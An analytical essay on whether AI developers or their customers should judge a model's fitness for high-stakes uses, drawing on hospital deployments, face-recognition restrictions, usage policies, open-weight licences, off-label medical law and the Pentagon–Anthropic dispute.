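# Who decides whether an AI model is fit for a high-stakes use: the developer or the customer

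## What it means for a model to be fit for a use

Hospitals, police forces and armies use AI systems for work in which a mistake can harm someone's health, take away their liberty or kill them. Most of these organisations did not build the models they use. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the organisation using it knows the work and is responsible for the result. Someone has to judge whether the system is fit for the job before it goes into use, and people disagree about who that should be.

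Four groups have a stake in the answer. A developer builds a model and releases or sells it. An integrator builds a product on another company's model and sells it. The customer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work. The people affected are the patients, suspects or civilians harmed by the system's errors, and they seldom have a contract with any of the others. In the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the developer is a "provider", a term that covers anyone who develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name. A company that integrates a model into a system is a "downstream provider", and the customer is a "deployer".

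### From release to the ward

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes how a European university hospital set up Qwen3-235B, a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in 2025 for anyone to download and run. A team installed the model on the hospital's own secure network and connected it to the patient records, which the hospital keeps in software from the American company Epic. The team also added software that searches the patient's data, the hospital's own documents and the medical literature when a clinician asks a question, then gives the model what it finds.

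Twenty-eight physicians from nine specialties tried the assistant for a month. They held 482 conversations, and 64% of the physicians used it daily, mostly to summarise records, look things up and draft notes. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and over five months 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations. These figures measure uptake, and a doctor who uses the assistant every day can still get a summary that omits an allergy. Voluntary feedback also fell off after the pilot, so the hospital was hearing less about errors while many more people were relying on the tool.

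The system to be judged changed between release and use. Alibaba released a model that takes in text and returns text. The hospital's team built it into an assistant that can fail because its search step fetched the wrong document, even if the model reads that document perfectly. On the ward, the outcome also depends on how closely a doctor checks the draft. A test of the model alone covers neither the search nor the doctor's check.

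The hospital in this case was both integrator and customer. In other cases, the developer is much more directly involved in patient care. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained a connection to Epic's records, five health-system leaders all set the same condition for trusting it.

### Fitness as a relation

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker defines a tool as adequate, or fit, for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use consists of who the users are, what method they follow, and the circumstances they work in. The tool has to suit all of these together, along with the purpose and whatever part of the world the tool represents. Parker writes mainly about scientific models such as climate simulations,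 but she intends her definitions to cover other tools too.

A tool can therefore be unfit for a use even when nothing in it is broken. Parker describes a mathematical model whose equations are very accurate but too complex for its users to pick out the explanation they need. She also describes a predictive model that amplifies errors common in the data people feed it. The model might do well if they estimated those data differently.

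Parker deliberately leaves open how likely "very likely" is, because that depends on how much is at stake in achieving the goal. Judging this is most of the difficulty in high-stakes work, so the definition used from here on makes the stakes explicit. A system is fit for purpose if it performs well enough at a named task, in a named setting, given the consequences of its failures. Whether a system is fit has no answer until all three are specified, so no one could yet test whether Qwen3-235B is "fit for medicine".

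Parker also distinguishes success in a single instance from reliability across a type of use. If an assistant catches one dangerous drug combination, the doctor using it has learned only that it worked in that case. Parker further distinguishes adequacy in practice, in the settings where people actually use a tool, from adequacy in principle, where highly competent and conscientious users follow an ideal method in favourable conditions. A developer's demonstration tends to be evidence of adequacy in principle, but the customer needs the tool to be adequate in practice, including on the night shift.

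Wallis (2026) objects to this approach in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, arguing that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard of evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them. Wallis's example comes from microbiome research and the objection is to an account of data models, so it does not automatically apply to AI products. But AI developers and their customers are normally separate too. If the developer does not know the purpose and the customer does not know the model, there may be nobody who can apply the definition, even if it is correct.

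People often confuse fitness with capability, legality and moral acceptability. Capability is what a system can do under some conditions, usually the developer's test conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in *AI RMF 1.0*, its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. A capable model can therefore be unfit for use in a particular hospital ward.

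Fitness is distinct from both legality and morality. A hospital may lawfully buy a scheduling tool that turns out to be useless to it, and a law may forbid a tool that works very well. A face-recognition system that identifies peaceful demonstrators for a secret police without error is fit for that purpose, but the purpose is wrong. Calling the system "unfit" confuses the objection, since greater accuracy makes such a system worse.

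### Intended use and off-label use

The intended use of an AI system is the task, users and conditions for which the developer says it was made. The AI Act's version, "intended purpose", includes the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve that purpose, so a customer who wants the system for a different job may find no performance figure for that job.

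In American medical device law, *Meaning of intended uses*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from more than the label, including advertising, spoken statements, the device's design and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. A firm therefore cannot safely print a narrow label and let its sales staff promise more. However, a firm's knowledge that clinicians are using its authorised device for something else is not enough on its own to show that the firm intends that use. A distributor or seller who intends a different use from the maker's must supply labelling for that use. This rule is relevant to integrators.

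Off-label use, a term from medicine, is use outside the stated or approved intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* gives examples such as prescribing a chemotherapy for a type of cancer its approval does not cover, giving a drug as a solution when it was approved as a capsule, or doubling the approved daily dose. Once the FDA has approved a drug, clinicians generally may prescribe it off-label when they judge this medically appropriate for the patient. The FDA adds that it has not determined the drug to be safe and effective for that use. Some off-label uses may still be sound, because the FDA's statement is about missing evidence.

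The idea applies to AI, though awkwardly. If a hospital buys software to summarise discharge letters but uses the summaries to decide who sees a doctor first, that is plainly off-label. The idea is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which the AI Act defines by their competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". A product meant for nearly everything has hardly any off-label uses, because its stated purpose excludes so little. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), which applies Parker's view to algorithmic decision models, says a model's specification should include the conditions under which the model is and is not relevant to the real task. The developer of a general-purpose model may be unable to list those conditions, in which case whoever picks the task has to do so.

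### Checking the product and checking the job

Engineers distinguish between verifying a system and validating it. Verification is checking that the system performs as its developer says it does. Validation is checking that it does the job the customer needs, under the customer's conditions. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces the questions that the software engineer Barry Boehm used in 1984 to explain the difference: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

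NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) keeps the distinction between verification and validation for AI systems. Under the draft, an evaluator can verify a system against a written specification without knowing who will use it, but must know the use case, the context and the organisation's particular requirements to validate it.

The meanings of "verification" and "validation" are not fully settled. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for assessing AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and invited comments on how to define both words. In machine learning, "validation data" are data that developers use to tune a model while building it, and the AI Act adopts that meaning. A developer's good validation results may therefore give a hospital no information about how the model would perform there. Parker recalls that Naomi Oreskes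 and two colleagues, writing about computer simulations in 1994, objected that both words suggest a certainty that no test of a model can provide.

Suppose a developer sells software that alerts staff when a patient may have a dangerous condition. The developer correctly states that the software catches 90% of patients who have the condition and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. One hospital uses it to screen 10,000 patients in an intensive care unit, where 10% have the condition. Another uses it to screen 10,000 patients in an outpatient clinic, where 0.1% do.

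| | Intensive care unit | Outpatient clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 1,000 | 10 |
| Cases the alert catches | 900 | 9 |
| Cases it misses | 100 | 1 |
| False alerts | 450 | about 500 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 67% | under 2% |

If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). The developer's two figures determine everything in that formula except *p*, which depends on where the model is used. If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes to check, the intensive care unit spends 15 minutes of nursing time for every case it finds, and the clinic spends more than nine hours.

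The tool may well be fit for the unit and unfit for the clinic, but the table does not prove it, because it omits the harm caused by false alerts and missed cases. The unit gets one false alert for every two cases caught, while the clinic gets about 55 for every case. If the follow-up is a quick blood test and the condition kills within a day, a clinic could reasonably accept 55 needless tests to save one life. If the follow-up is an operation, 450 needless operations might be too many even for the intensive care unit. The software's accuracy figures cannot settle how many false alarms are acceptable for each case caught, because that is a value judgement.

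The example also favors the developer by assuming that the 90% and the 5% hold in both places. Patients in intensive care are sicker and have more tests on file than people in a clinic, so the real rates could easily differ. Verification could confirm the developer's figures for the patients in its own tests, but validating the tool for a ward requires someone who knows that ward.

### Four powers inside "who decides"

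The question of who decides bundles together at least four powers, and different parties can hold them.

The developer or the integrator normally states the intended use, in a label, a contract or a model card (a short document that sets out a model's intended uses, test results and limitations). American medical device law also makes this a duty. Under the eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, directions can be inadequate because they leave out or misstate the purposes and conditions for which the maker intends the device. The power to state the intended use matters because a narrow statement makes more of what customers do off-label.

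Whoever judges fitness judges a particular use in a particular place. In off-label prescribing, the doctor makes this judgment. Hospitals do the same with software, and some have decided that certain uses of available AI features should wait. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) reported that a health system in Savannah, Georgia, had put off 50 AI features in its records software and planned to bring them in gradually under clinical oversight. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) collected similar refusals from technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere.

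A customer can block a use of a model by leaving a feature switched off. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can forbid a use in its usage policy, the contract terms that limit what customers may do, and can close the account of a customer who ignores them. Alibaba cannot cut off the copy of Qwen3-235B that runs inside the European hospital's network. A regulator may be able to block a use that both the developer and the customer have approved.

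The patient suffers the injury, but who pays for it afterwards depends on contracts, the promises about quality that the law reads into a sale, and the courts.

Arguments about fitness often treat a reason for giving someone one of these powers as a reason for giving them another. A developer knows its model best, which is a good reason to have it write the statement of intended use, but giving it a veto over what a hospital does requires a further argument. Likewise, a hospital that will bear the consequences of a failure has a strong claim to judge the use, but that doesn't mean it knows how the developer trained the model.

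NIST says in its 2023 framework that everyone involved shares responsibility for determining whether AI is an appropriate tool for a given purpose. This gives no guidance when the developer and the customer disagree. There are three main answers to who should then prevail: the developer, the customer, or a rule or third party that binds them both.

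## The case for the developer

The argument for letting the developer decide has four premises. The developer knows things about the model that no customer knows. Some of the model's failures will not show up in any trial a customer could run. A company that releases a dangerous product is responsible for the uses it could have foreseen. Finally, a company is free not to sell. If all four premises are true, a customer should not be able to overrule a developer that declares its model unfit for a job.

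### What the developer knows

Only the developer has seen the training data and internal test results and knows which tests it skipped. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Face API, a face-recognition service that other organisations build into their own systems, states that the company has not heavily tested the service on people under 18 or over 65. Without that disclosure, a care home would have had no particular reason to check how well the service works on older people.

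Customers can know even less about where a model's behaviour comes from. Many developers train their models partly on the outputs of other companies' models and rarely disclose this in a standard way, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). (An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.) A customer then cannot tell whether a model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from the company that released it or from an earlier model.

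A customer's trial is also too small to find rare failures. Suppose the European hospital's assistant makes a dangerous error once in every 5,000 conversations. The chance of seeing the error at least once in the pilot's 482 conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^482, or about 9%. Over the 14,910 conversations that followed, the hospital should expect it about three times. A developer serving a hundred such hospitals could have about 300 cases to learn from.

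The developer has that advantage only if it hears about the failures. Alibaba can't see what its model does when a hospital runs it on the hospital's own network. Running the model on the developer's servers helps, but only to a degree. OpenAI concedes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may know little about the user, the setting or the purpose of a request when customers use its models through another company's platform.

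The developer also cannot see the ward or the care home, so Microsoft leaves part of the evaluation to customers, advising them to check error rates thoroughly in settings where most people are young or old. The developer's defenders reasonably reply that refusing a use takes less knowledge than approving it. One disqualifying fact about the model may be enough to refuse, while approval requires knowing about the patients, the staff and the consequences of each kind of error. This argument is strongest for flaws that would matter in every setting. A blanket refusal also excludes customers whose own checks would have caught the errors.

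Much of this could be an argument for disclosure. If the developer told the hospital everything it knew, the hospital could add its own knowledge and judge better than either could alone. So the case for a veto depends on the developer having knowledge it can't or won't share. A developer that keeps its test results secret for commercial reasons has a weak claim to authority based on them.

The developer also has reasons to misdescribe what it knows. Overclaiming, for example, can help it market the model. Fox's *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* relays an Associated Press report in which engineers and researchers disputed OpenAI's claim of human-like accuracy for Whisper, its speech-recognition model. Fox adds that Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patient records, over allegations that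 the company had overpromised accuracy.

In contracts, developers have the opposite incentive, because a warning costs them nothing and may shift the blame. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, states in its *Service Terms* that its AI services are not intended to be used by themselves for clinical decisions. The clause applies equally to Comprehend Medical, which analyses medical text, and to Polly, which reads text aloud, so a hospital can't learn from it where each product is weak. A refusal to sell is better evidence of a real concern than an advertisement or a disclaimer, because it costs the developer revenue.

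### Answerable, and free to refuse

OpenAI could foresee that someone would use a free speech-recognition model to write up doctors' appointments. A company that can foresee a harm and easily prevent it has some duty to do so, whatever its documentation says. But this duty justifies a veto only to the extent that the developer accepts responsibility for the result. AWS makes the customer responsible for any liability from clinical use. The *Usage Policy* of the AI company Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations from its Claude models, and that person "remains responsible" for their accuracy. A developer can't reasonably demand the final decision on the grounds that it bears responsibility if its contract assigns that responsibility to the customer. Defenders of a developer veto can reply that an injured patient who never signed the contract may still blame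 the developer, in public or in court.

The developer's freedom to refuse is the hardest premise to dispute, but it is the weakest support for the developer's case, because a right to block one use gives the developer no authority to declare any other use fit. Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras, as Biometric Update reported. The department could still judge for itself what its officers needed, but it couldn't have Microsoft's product.

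### From advice to withdrawal

A developer that has judged a use unfit can act on that judgement in several ways, here in rough order from weakest to strongest.

| Means | What the developer does | How a customer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends against a use | Ignore it |
| Usage policy | Forbids the use by contract | Break the contract and escape notice |
| Licence restriction | Attaches the ban to a model anyone can download | Break the licence on its own computers |
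| Vetted access | Approves particular customers and uses | Mislead the reviewer |
| Technical block | Removes a feature or makes the model refuse | Disguise the request |
| Market withdrawal | Stops selling to a whole group | Buy from someone else |

Amazon at first only advised police on how to use Rekognition, its face-matching service. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the software's default threshold for reporting a match, a score of 80%, was wrong for police work and that police should use 99% (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). The advice was not binding, and some police users disregarded it.

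OpenAI sets a binding rule for some Whisper users and only advises others. The company told Fox that its usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses for customers who use Whisper through its servers. For people who download the model, OpenAI only recommends in the model card against using it in "high-risk domains".

The usage policies in force in late 2026 are fairly strict about high-stakes work. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in medicine, employment, credit and similar areas without human review. Police and national-security uses need OpenAI's approval, and the company can grant exceptions case by case. Anthropic requires a qualified person with the power to change a high-risk recommendation to review it before anyone relies on it, and the individual affected must be told about the AI. If Claude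 controls machinery that could injure someone, a controller independent of the model must enforce the limits on speed, force or dose. Anthropic bans any use that makes or suggests decisions to investigate, arrest or sentence people.

Apart from the bans, these rules are mostly about procedure. Both companies require someone competent to check the model's output, but neither certifies that its model reads a scan well enough for a given clinic, so the customer's own staff largely judge whether it is fit for use. Anthropic does weigh the stakes to some extent, since it waives human review for some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. This is presumably because a mistake there costs the insurer money but doesn't harm the claimant.

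Developers can also change these rules on their own. In 2025 Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such exemption, so an integrator selling a claims tool to insurers could have become subject to the requirements from one year to the next.

OpenAI once went further and reviewed customers' applications before launch. According to the policy's changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying on monitoring instead. Judging every customer's use in advance takes a lot of work, and OpenAI now requires prior approval for only a few categories.

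### Restrictions on downloaded models

Developers have to rely on the licence to restrict how a downloaded model is used. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined the licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of the almost 650,000 models with a licence, 12.1% had one that restricts what people may do with the model, and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. They also studied 308 licences that people had made with an online generator. The clauses that matter most for high-stakes use, those about activities that risk death or bodily harm, were chosen least often, perhaps because few people could picture a text model hurting anyone.

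Popular models are not much more restricted. Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 had a use policy attached, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in the model cards or licences, so a hospital could read everything that comes with Qwen and still miss the policy.

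Google has moved away from restricting how its open-weight Gemma models are used. The *Gemma Terms of Use* made a list of prohibited uses part of the licence, but Google released *Gemma 4* (2026) under the Apache 2.0 licence. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 grants rights so broad that they leave no legal room for limits on use.

Restrictions that do exist are hard to enforce. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer may have nothing to license. They found that developers had suspended some accounts, but that none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. McDuff and colleagues add that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking".

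This objection applies more strongly to fraudsters than to hospitals. A hospital has lawyers, insurers and a reputation to protect, so it may well obey a clause even if nobody would sue to enforce it. McDuff and colleagues also see promise in public reporting of violations and in "fingerprints" that identify a model after release. But a clause can influence a hospital only if the hospital knows about it, and most popular open-weight models carry no such clause.

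### Choosing the customers

Microsoft introduced Limited Access for face recognition in 2022. New customers had to apply, and existing ones had a year to get approval. An applicant must already work directly with a Microsoft account team, choose its intended use from a list and pass a vetting process. Microsoft makes the final decision at its "sole discretion". Approved uses include verifying the identity of someone who opens an account and identifying missing persons. The scheme was still running in 2026.

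Of the methods in the table, vetting comes closest to judging fitness, because it considers a particular customer for a particular use. But Microsoft still learns about the setting mostly from the applicant.

The AI laboratories now run similar schemes for cybersecurity, where the same skill can help defend a network or break into one. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets access. OpenAI warns customers that buying its services does not guarantee admission to Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company can narrow or withdraw access it has granted, and it reviews applicants for the highest tier with the US government. Both companies ask about the intended work, but they are mainly concerned with misuse, and a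 trustworthy applicant may still have chosen an unsuitable model.

Technical blocks don't depend on anyone's honesty. Microsoft has ended general access to the Face API features that guessed people's emotions, gender and age, keeping them only for selected accessibility products. A block is much less useful when the permitted and forbidden uses look alike. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that is identical to an innocent one. Similarly, the summary a hospital uses to decide who sees a doctor first may be identical to one it would put in a discharge letter.

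### Leaving a market

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling face recognition altogether, and Amazon announced a one-year halt on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft announced that it would not sell the technology to US police departments. The companies lost sales by refusing, though they also earned some goodwill at the time.

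Amazon later extended its halt "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021), and it was still in the AWS terms in May 2026. The halt is narrower than the headlines suggested, because it covers only police departments that use the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations and exempts searches for missing persons. When the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation. Law enforcement agencies that do use face comparison in investigations must instead meet conditions set by AWS. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology.

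Microsoft's ban on US police use was also still in force in 2026. The company has added a worldwide ban on police using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

Nobody elected these companies to set police policy, and they more or less admitted it. Amazon hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to pass rules, and Microsoft promised to keep its restriction until there was strong regulation "grounded in human rights". Both restrictions were meant to be temporary, but six years later they remain, and each company decides when its own will end. OpenAI has raised a similar concern about cybersecurity, writing that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures separate good uses of AI from bad ones than leave that to "private fiat".

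The usual reply is that a company needs a mandate to compel people, but not to decline their business. That seems right when the customer has other suppliers. But then the refusal may protect nobody, because a police force that Microsoft turns away can buy a worse system from a less careful company. If there are only a few suppliers and they all refuse, the people affected are better protected, but a handful of private firms have in effect made the law. The reply is even harder to accept when the customer is an elected government, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use.

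## The case for the customer

A hospital or an army might object that the developer is judging the model rather than its use. Success also depends on the cases the model is given, the people who check its output and what would happen without it. The customer knows most of this and controls some of it. The customer also has a professional or public mandate to do the work, and must answer for the result to a court, a licensing body or the voters.

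### What a clinic can add to a model

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. The tool checks a patient's record at each stage of a visit and warns the clinician of possible mistakes. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that stays until the clinician acknowledges it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's staff adapted the tool.

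Much of that work depended on things OpenAI could not have known. Penda put Kenyan treatment guidelines into the model's instructions and stopped it from recommending tests the clinics couldn't do. Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The questions clinicians had skipped were reasonable, but asking them all would have changed their routine too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Staff also learned that an alert came too late if it appeared when the patient left for the pharmacy, because by then the clinician had explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back.

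Even so, in the first month, clinicians who saw the tool's red alerts left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but didn't display. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers, and the share of unresolved alerts fell substantially. The model hadn't changed, so Penda couldn't have predicted which result it would get by testing GPT-4o alone.

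Independent physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A later randomised trial of the tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial found no sign of harm, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians made better decisions with it. AI Consult therefore looks fit for catching clinicians' mistakes, but nobody has yet shown that it helps more patients recover.

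Penda's experience supports a broader argument in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) that evaluation should start from the particular patients and task a hospital wants a tool for. The paper gives the example of Epic's sepsis warning, which performed far worse in an outside test than Epic had advertised.

### Errors with the tool and without it

A model can be worth using even if it makes more mistakes than a doctor, as long as someone checks its work. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 discharge summaries and 20 contain a dangerous error, while doctors writing on their own would make 10. If the reviewing doctors catch 80% of the model's errors, four remain, and patients are safer than before. If the reviewers get used to good drafts and catch only 30%, 14 remain, which is more than the doctors would make without the model.

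Let *m* be the model's error rate and *b* the doctors' own. If reviewers add no errors, the reviewed drafts are safer than the doctors' own whenever the reviewers catch more than 1 − *b*/*m* of the model's errors, which here is half. The developer can estimate *m*, at least on its own test cases, but only the hospital can measure *b* and find out how carefully its doctors review.

This is a good reason to let the hospital make the comparison, though it may choose one that makes the model look good. Staff without a language model seldom work unaided. Before AI Consult, Penda used reminders based on fixed rules for common conditions. Together with other improvements, they raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, according to Korom and colleagues. The reminders covered too few conditions to do everything Penda wanted, but a clinic that had never tried them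 could credit a language model with gains that these much simpler reminders could have produced.

### Off-label freedom in medicine

Medicine offers the main precedent for letting customers use a product in ways its maker has not specified. Under *Practice of medicine*, section 396 of title 21 of the U.S. Code (2024), which Congress added to American device law in 1997, nothing in the federal food and drug law may "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. The FDA can still restrict how a company sells or labels the device, and companies may not promote unapproved uses. A clinician can therefore choose uses beyond those the maker advertises and has to justify.

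The Supreme Court endorsed this arrangement in 2001 in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee*, calling off-label use "an accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating devices without interfering in medicine. The case concerned bone screws that the FDA had twice refused to clear for use in the spine. The maker then won clearance to sell them for arm and leg bones. Patients with screws in their spines sued, alleging that the company and its consultant had misled the FDA about the intended use. If they were right, the company had relied on surgeons' freedom to use devices off-label to get around the FDA's refusals.

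One reason to let doctors use products off-label is that the FDA evaluates a product for the population in the maker's studies, while a doctor treats one patient, who may be different. The FDA (2017) added in a memorandum that some patients have a disease with no proven treatment, or have already tried every approved one. Doctors may also discover good uses before a maker seeks approval for them. *Physician-Directed Applications*, from the neurosurgeons' association AANS, points out that some off-label uses have become the standard of care and appear in textbooks. A hospital whose patients differ from those in an AI developer's tests can make much the same argument.

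Doctors need a licence to have this freedom, and getting one takes years of training. In an older information sheet, the FDA tells doctors who use a product off-label to be well informed about it, rely on sound medical evidence and keep records of its effects. Their hospital may also require its own review.

The rules on consent for off-label prescribing vary. At an FDA hearing in 2016, several patients who had suffered adverse events told the agency they hadn't known the use was unapproved, and that knowing would have affected their decision. China's 2021 Physician Law is stricter and requires evidence, informed consent and an internal review for off-label prescribing. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that courts often hold hospitals liable when these are missing.

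Malpractice law gives doctors a reason to use this freedom carefully. In Europe, a doctor who prescribes off-label takes full responsibility for any harm, even if the patient agreed, according to *Off-label drugs in laryngology*. Clinicians who use AI must still judge for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that adopting a poorly validated tool too early could be negligent, and that unreasonably refusing to use a well-validated one could eventually be negligent too. Hospitals share the responsibility, since they owe their clinicians training and technical support. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the body handling negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

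The freedom has also become narrower. In 2020 the FDA banned devices that give patients electric shocks to stop them injuring themselves, but left similar devices legal for habits such as smoking. The one American centre that used them for self-injury sued. *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (Li, Siddiqui and Gibbs, 2022) explains that the centre won two to one because section 396 allowed the FDA to ban a device but not one use of it. (Gibbs represented the centre.) The dissenting judge thought that the power to ban a device entirely could reasonably include banning its worst use. In December 2022 Congress amended the law on *Banned devices* in the U.S. Code so that the FDA can ban a single use, and section 396 no longer protects a clinician who wants the device for that use.

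Section 396 is a weaker precedent for AI customers than it first appears. It restrains a regulator, so it doesn't require developers to sell or stop them from forbidding uses by contract. It also applies only to products already lawfully marketed as medical devices, which general-purpose models such as Qwen3-235B usually aren't. Using an unapproved device can be strong evidence of negligence in British and EU law, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*.

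Section 396 also protects a licensed practitioner's judgement about a particular patient, whereas a hospital that switches on a feature is deciding for every patient. A police force is even less comparable to a practitioner, because it has no duty to act in a suspect's medical or personal interest.

### An elected government as the customer

The military can base its claim to decide on its accountability to elected leaders, rather than on a professional licence like a doctor's. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk, and in August 2026 a federal court set that designation aside. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that had supported the government in a related case, objected the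 next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company embedded in military systems can't reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". He believes those most accountable to the American people should set the terms of war.

The argument is persuasive about one part of the decision, which is how many false alarms to accept for each missile intercepted. That is a value judgement about the public's safety, so the person who makes it should be someone voters can remove, which is true of a president but not of the chief executive of Anthropic.

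In a podcast interview reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael said he had put scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, and the company had offered an exception for each. Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that this didn't help because the department couldn't predict everything it might do with AI over the next 20 years. Axios's *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that other officials also considered it unworkable to argue over individual uses with a supplier.

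Anthropic replied that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to particular operations. It also argued that today's leading models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That last claim is factual, and winning an election doesn't help anyone assess it. The government may have the authority to accept a one-in-a-million risk, but it still needs to know whether the risk is that small or is actually one in a thousand.

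The planning argument works better against case-by-case permission than against a fixed limit that both sides sign at the start. Planners can buy another system for a use they know the contract excludes, but they can't easily cope with a supplier that might withdraw halfway through an operation. Michael's 20-year horizon is also a problem for the Pentagon's own position, because if nobody can predict the uses, nobody has tested the model for them. A clause permitting every lawful use gives the military the decision on each one, but someone in the military still has to assess whether the model is fit for it.

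### Whether customers can judge

A customer can have the right to decide without being good at deciding. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed a 2024 survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. The survey asked hospitals whether they checked their predictive AI for accuracy, checked it for bias and monitored it after launch. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 65.6% had checked most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients. Almost a third did none of the three checks for most of their models. Bielick and colleagues note that rural hospitals and those serving the poorest areas evaluate least, although their patients may need the most protection. Penda, by contrast, had a clinical quality team that could inspect more than 8,000 model calls a day.

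Small customers also have too few cases to measure a model's detection rate precisely. The outpatient clinic that screened 10,000 people had only ten with the dangerous condition. If the software catches nine of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 56% to almost 100% (a 95% confidence interval). If ten such clinics pooled their results and the software had caught 90 of 100 cases, they could narrow this range to between 82% and 95%.

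The usual reply is that a customer can hire the expertise it lacks. Pooling resources with other customers is cheaper, and Bielick and colleagues also want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local testing. These measures can make up for a shortage of statisticians or patients, but they can't recover facts that the developer keeps secret, such as what it trained the model on. Bielick and colleagues also question whether hospitals that can't evaluate AI safely should use it. If they shouldn't, the customer's authority would depend on its competence.

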